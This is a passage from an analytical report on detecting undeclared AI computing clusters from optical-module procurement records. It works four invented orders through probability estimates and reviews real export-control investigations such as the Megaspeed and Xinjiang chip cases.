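The 77 percent figure is too high for two features of the same network, because one decision often determines both. A buyer who follows Cisco's parts list for Nvidia GB300 racks gets flat-top modules for the servers, 64-port switches, and finned modules for those switches. The parts are the same whether the cluster is hidden, declared or meant for weather forecasting.

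An order for a supercomputer like SAKURAONE could therefore pass the reach, shape and switch tests. All three results would show only that the order is for a fast network of accelerators, so an analyst should not count them as separate pieces of evidence.

In the last column of the table, the second test flags 95 percent of the hidden clusters that the first test caught and half of the first test's false alarms. With a base rate of 1 in 100, that leaves about 86 hidden clusters and 248 false alarms, so an order flagged by both tests has a 26 percent chance of being a hidden cluster.

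The shape and ratio tests can also miss an AI back-end order for the same reason. If the server-end modules arrive inside the servers, a separate optics invoice will list no flat-top modules and no servers to divide by. Both tests will then come back negative, and the second result adds little to the first.

A rough way to avoid counting the same evidence twice is to use only the strongest of the reach, shape and switch results, then look for evidence from another source. A delivery of accelerators, a new power connection or the wording of a tender will often add more than another detail from the same invoice. Timing is partly independent of those three results because it depends on the construction schedule, but it may not distinguish AI clusters from large supercomputers, which also tend to receive their modules all at once.

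### Four orders

The four orders below are invented, and all of them arrive during a shortage. The percentages in the calculations are also invented, and most come from the earlier examples.

| Order | 800G modules | Other equipment | Delivery | Buyer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1,024 flat-top DR8, 3,072 finned DR8 | 48 switches with 64 ports | One month | A property company |
| B | 2,400 finned 2xFR4 | 20 switches with 64 ports | 24 monthly batches | A cloud company with three declared data centers |
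| C | 256 ZR | Line systems for two fiber pairs | Six weeks | A small network operator |
| D | 80 ZR+, 400 2xLR4, 512 flat-top DR8, 1,536 finned DR8 | 24 switches with 64 ports, four routers | Five months | A national carrier |

#### Order A: matched flat-top and finned modules

The property company has no known AI project, so the analyst starts with odds of 1 to 10 that a large order like this is for an AI back-end network. The combination of flat-top and finned modules is 25 times as common in orders for such networks as in others. Delivery in one month during a shortage is about 1.7 times as common. The odds become

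(1/10) × 25 × 1.7 = about 4 to 1, or 81 percent.

The DR8 code would raise this to 85 percent if counted as separate evidence, but it shouldn't be, because the flat-top modules already make it likely that the links run between servers and switches in one building.

The quantities are stronger evidence. A non-blocking, two-layer network for 1,024 accelerators needs 32 leaf switches and 16 spine switches. These 48 switches have 3,072 ports, one for each finned module in the order, and there is one flat-top module for each accelerator. Few orders for anything except an AI cluster or a similar supercomputer would match so well. A real buyer would probably add some spares, but a chance above 90 percent that the order is for one of these systems seems reasonable.

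The analyst then looks for a declared cluster or a publicly announced supercomputer of that size. If there isn't one, the company may be hiding a cluster, but it may also have filed its declaration late or be buying for a tenant whose cluster the inspectors already know. If 30 percent of unmatched AI orders are for hidden clusters, the chance that this order is for one is 0.9 × 0.3 = 27 percent.

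That is enough to ask the company where the equipment is, and to request an inspection if it can't answer. The cluster would fill about 15 racks and draw roughly 2 megawatts, well below the 10 megawatts at which satellites reliably identify a site, so the purchase record could be an inspector's best lead.

#### Order B: FR4 modules over two years

The absence of flat-top modules halves the odds, and slow delivery during a shortage reduces them by more than a third:

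(1/10) × 0.51 × 0.63 = about 0.03 to 1, or 3 percent.

The new switches have room for only 1,280 of the 2,400 modules, so at least 1,120 must go into other equipment. That fits an upgrade in which most links run from a new switch to an older one. Two layers of uplinks for about 7,200 ordinary servers would use the whole order, and three data centers could easily hold that many servers.

The answer depends heavily on the buyer. Meta uses FR4 modules in both its front-end and back-end networks. If a company like Meta placed the order and the analyst started with even odds, the chance would be 24 percent instead of 3. Even then, the analyst doesn't need to investigate further, because the batches went to declared sites, where inspectors can look at the switches on their next visit. The analyst should record the delivery addresses and add the modules to the company's running total.

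#### Order C: coherent modules and line systems

The 256 modules make 128 links, which fill two fiber pairs at 64 wavelengths each and carry 102 terabits per second in total. They are almost certainly not for a network inside a building. Module shape and switch port count do little to distinguish the remaining possibilities, which are a carrier's route, an ordinary link between cloud data centers, and a link between AI sites.

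Suppose that 1 in 20 such orders connects AI sites. The analyst finds that one end of the route is a carrier exchange and the other is a building with its own electrical substation and no listed tenant. If half of all routes between AI sites have an end like that, compared with 2 percent of other routes, the odds become

(1/19) × (50/2) = 1.3 to 1, or 57 percent.

One fact about the destination has changed the estimate more than anything in the order could, but it isn't proof. The building could be a cryptocurrency mine, for example. Koopmanschap and Barten cite a US government count of 137 such sites, some drawing up to 500 megawatts.

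The link's capacity doesn't indicate how many accelerators are in the building. Four 800G links might be enough for a training run across two sites with about 3,000 GPUs, so 128 links could serve a large cluster or a company that moves a lot of data. To tell which, the analyst should ask the operator which company uses the building and check whether short-range modules were delivered there.

#### Order D: a mixed order from a carrier

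This order should be split before it is classified. The coherent and LR4 modules and the routers suit a carrier's long-distance network. The DR8 modules and switches form a complete network for 512 accelerators, with 16 leaf switches, 8 spine switches and a finned module in every port. The DR8 modules make up 81 percent of the modules in the order. Classifying the whole order as telecom would miss this cluster, which draws about a megawatt.

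Suppose that carriers place 10 percent of orders for AI back-end networks and 30 percent of other large orders. Knowing that the buyer is a carrier then divides the odds by three. Applied to the short-range part of the order, the calculation is

(1/10) × (1/3) × 25 = 0.83 to 1, or 45 percent.

Without the carrier label, the probability that the order is for an AI back-end network would be 71 percent. If the carrier has announced an AI data center and the analyst starts with even odds, the probability is 96 percent. The buyer's current projects are much more informative than its industry.

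A buyer's industry can be misleading, as Deutsche Telekom's AI data center in Germany shows. At four modules per GPU, its 10,000 GPUs would need 40,000 modules. IEEE ComSoc says the company is considering 20,000 more GPUs, which would need another 80,000. The worldwide forecast for coherent 800G modules in 2026 was just over 200,000, so one AI site could use more 800G modules than a national carrier's entire long-distance network.

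Other carriers run data centers too. China Telecom's Xinjiang subsidiary operates at least four, according to C4ADS (2026), and provides services to organizations that the US government and others have linked to the Chinese military or intelligence services. A carrier with several data centers has obvious places to put an AI cluster, though a data center doesn't necessarily contain one.

Deutsche Telekom's site is public, so an inspector who asked about its modules would probably get a simple answer. The carrier in Order D should likewise be able to name a site with 512 accelerators. If it can't, the inspector should ask to see where the 24 switches are.

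### What procurement records have exposed

Investigators have used procurement records to find planned and existing AI data centers, but in the best-known cases they relied on chips, servers and project descriptions rather than optics.

In July 2025 Bloomberg reported that Chinese companies planned to install about 115,000 restricted Nvidia chips in dozens of data centers, mostly in one state-backed compound in Xinjiang. Bloomberg based this on investment approvals, tenders and corporate filings, according to RCR Wireless' *China aims to deploy 115,000 Nvidia AI GPUs*. Reporters also confirmed a construction site in Yiwu County.

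The documents showed what companies planned to do, and American officials doubted that China could get so many restricted chips. The headline of The Asia Business Daily's *China Secures 115,000 Nvidia AI Chips to Build Data Centers* describes the plan as a completed purchase, but the article questions whether China could get the chips at all.

Purchases of 800G modules might have helped settle the question. The designs described earlier use between 1.5 and 4 modules per accelerator, so 115,000 chips would need roughly 170,000 to 460,000 modules. Deliveries on that scale would suggest that the companies had found the chips. If the inspector could also see sales by Chinese suppliers, a lack of deliveries would suggest that they hadn't.

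*Hardwired Repression* (Kondi, 2026), a C4ADS investigation of surveillance in the Uyghur region, started with about 420,000 projects that local and paramilitary authorities had approved. C4ADS identified those that mentioned data centers, so it relied on the wording of the documents rather than on network equipment.

One of its case studies is a vocational school that signed a 796,900 yuan (about $113,000) contract for a "smart campus" in October 2024. The contract specified Intel processors, Nvidia or AMD graphics cards and 15 facial-recognition devices. The graphics cards were consumer models below the threshold for export controls. This was a serious finding about surveillance, but there is no reason a search for 800G optics would have turned it up. Kondi also warns against generalizing from the case studies.

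C4ADS's *Chinese Procurement of Restricted AI Chips* (2026) describes a contract that includes network equipment. Peking University's Health Science Center bought an Nvidia QM9700 InfiniBand switch in a single lot with a Dell storage system and a Huawei server. The QM9700 has 64 ports at 400G and takes twin-port 800G modules. C4ADS drew attention to the switch because it is itself subject to export controls. The contract gave its purpose as a medical AI platform, so the switch was not needed to identify the project as AI.

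The same switch would be more useful as evidence in a contract with a vague purpose. One QM9700 can connect at most 64 accelerators at full speed, so an order for just one would suggest a small cluster, or perhaps only fast storage.

### The errors each record causes

Tenders and project approvals tend to cause false alarms about equipment that never arrives. The Wire China's *How the PLA has tried to get around chip export controls* reports that Chinese military units and academies sought specific models of AI hardware 540 times between 2019 and 2025. Nearly half of the requests were for Nvidia's A100 and A800 chips. Adding up these requests would measure demand, not the military's computing capacity.

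Costello found that Chinese records frequently hid American accelerators by describing the servers that contained them as domestic. A separate optics invoice might help identify such servers, because a "domestic" server that needs Nvidia's flat-top modules probably contains Nvidia network adapters. Costello also found military buyers renting computing power from outside providers. Their own purchase records would then list no hardware, so an analyst would have to look at the provider's purchases instead.

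Invoices are better evidence that a sale took place, but they may not show what the equipment contains. Chinese tax invoices showed that the company Sharetronic sold almost 300 AI servers to a Shenzhen subsidiary for $92 million, according to Tom's Hardware's *Chinese Nvidia Cloud Partner procured 300 servers with banned AI GPUs*. The invoices listed the server models but not the chips inside. Of the servers, 276 were a Super Micro model that holds eight GPUs, so they could contain about 2,200 GPUs in total. The server invoices alone couldn't show whether those GPUs were in one cluster or spread among many customers. An order for several thousand optical modules to one address would be good evidence of a cluster.

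Trade data and sellers' counts can contradict each other. Megaspeed, a Singapore data-center company that became Nvidia's largest customer in Southeast Asia, imported at least 17,544 GB300 chips into Malaysia in November 2025, according to Bloomberg's analysis of Malaysian trade records. Nvidia says it had banned sales to the company five months earlier. Stanciuc (2026), in *Megaspeed imported $787m of Nvidia chips after the 2025 ban*, adds that Nvidia gave American officials a count of the chips sold to Megaspeed through hardware partners, and that Bloomberg found this count was 50,000 chips too low.

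An optics manufacturer that sold through distributors could undercount in the same way. At four modules per chip, the 17,544 chips would need about 70,000 modules, so an inspector could check whether close to that many reached the data centers that were supposed to hold the chips.

| Record | Typical false alarm | Typical miss |
|---|---|---|
| Tender or approval | The buyer never gets the equipment | The buyer makes a private purchase |
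| Contract | One suspicious part belongs to an ordinary project | A server or a mixed lot conceals the accelerators |
| Invoice | A reseller is buying stock for many customers | The modules are on another company's invoice |
| Trade data | The goods are passing through to another country | A broad customs category conceals the optics |
| Seller's count | The total includes canceled or returned goods | The total omits sales through partners |

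Published reports also miss much of the diverted hardware. Epoch AI traced nearly 300,000 H100-equivalents of diverted or missing chips to indictments and press investigations, less than half of its median estimate for the total. A search that finds no diverted hardware is therefore weak evidence that none exists, especially for optics, which few investigators have looked for.

### What to do with a positive result

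A positive result is enough reason to ask a question, and sometimes to request an inspection, but not to find that the buyer has broken the agreement. Even a very suspicious optics order usually has several other explanations.

Baker and colleagues set out a series of increasingly forceful responses to ambiguous evidence:

- A request for clarification, perhaps through a permanent commission of experts from both sides.
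- A focused investigation of the organization or site, with more interviews, more inspections or closer satellite coverage.
- More intrusive checks than the agreement normally allows, with the other side's cooperation.
- In extreme cases, a demand to switch off some or all of the AI clusters while the investigation continues.
- A partial penalty, to discourage a state from building up a serious violation through many ambiguous ones.

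For optics, it is usually right to stop at the first two until inspectors have found accelerators. An inspector could ask for the delivery address, the serial numbers of the switches and the number of servers they connect, then visit to check. Baker and colleagues suggest that the other parties could treat a state's refusal to cooperate as a sign of a violation, as in nuclear inspections.

Asking buyers where their modules are is also a better second test than looking at the same invoice again. In the example with 10,000 orders, the first test flagged 90 hidden clusters and 495 innocent orders. If 90 percent of the innocent buyers can show inspectors their modules, and half of the buyers with hidden clusters satisfy the inspectors with false answers, about 45 hidden clusters and 50 innocent orders remain. The chance that a remaining order hides a cluster is then about 48 percent, up from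 15 percent. The inspectors miss half of the flagged clusters but have 95 sites to visit instead of 585.

Arms exports offer a precedent for such checks. Under the Blue Lantern program, which Wasil and colleagues describe, the US State Department checks buyers before granting an export license, before shipment and after delivery. An inspector could likewise ask about a large optics order while the supplier is still filling it, when the buyer has fewer opportunities to move the equipment.

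The Megaspeed case shows how long it can take to get from suspicious purchases to a conclusion. The US Commerce Department opened an investigation in 2024 and asked Nvidia for its sales records in May 2025, according to Evertiq's *US confirms criminal export control investigation into Megaspeed* (2026). Tom's Hardware's *Former Chinese gaming company with China govt ties accused of smuggling* reports that officials had noticed Megaspeed's chip imports didn't match the capacity of its disclosed data centers. The last step of the procedure makes the same comparison for optics.

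Physical checks didn't settle the matter quickly. Nvidia said in November 2025 that its inventory checks had found everything in the right place, and a month later it said it had checked more warehouses holding the missing hardware. But Stanciuc reports that two of the eight data-center operators Nvidia told Washington it had visited said they had no Megaspeed equipment. Inspectors need an accurate list of sites, and they should match serial numbers instead of relying on the buyer's or seller's total.

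In February 2026 Singapore's police found insufficient evidence that Megaspeed's former chief executive had committed an offense, though they issued a warning for knowingly providing inaccurate information. The US Justice Department has since taken over a criminal investigation of the company. Megaspeed says it has cooperated with American inspections and has hired a law firm to lead a "comprehensive census" of its GPUs, according to CNA's *Nvidia customer Megaspeed says it cooperated with US inspections* (2026). As of November 11, 2026, no charges against Megaspeed or Nvidia had been reported, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. Commerce Pauses Megaspeed Inquiry After Justice Department Request* (2026).
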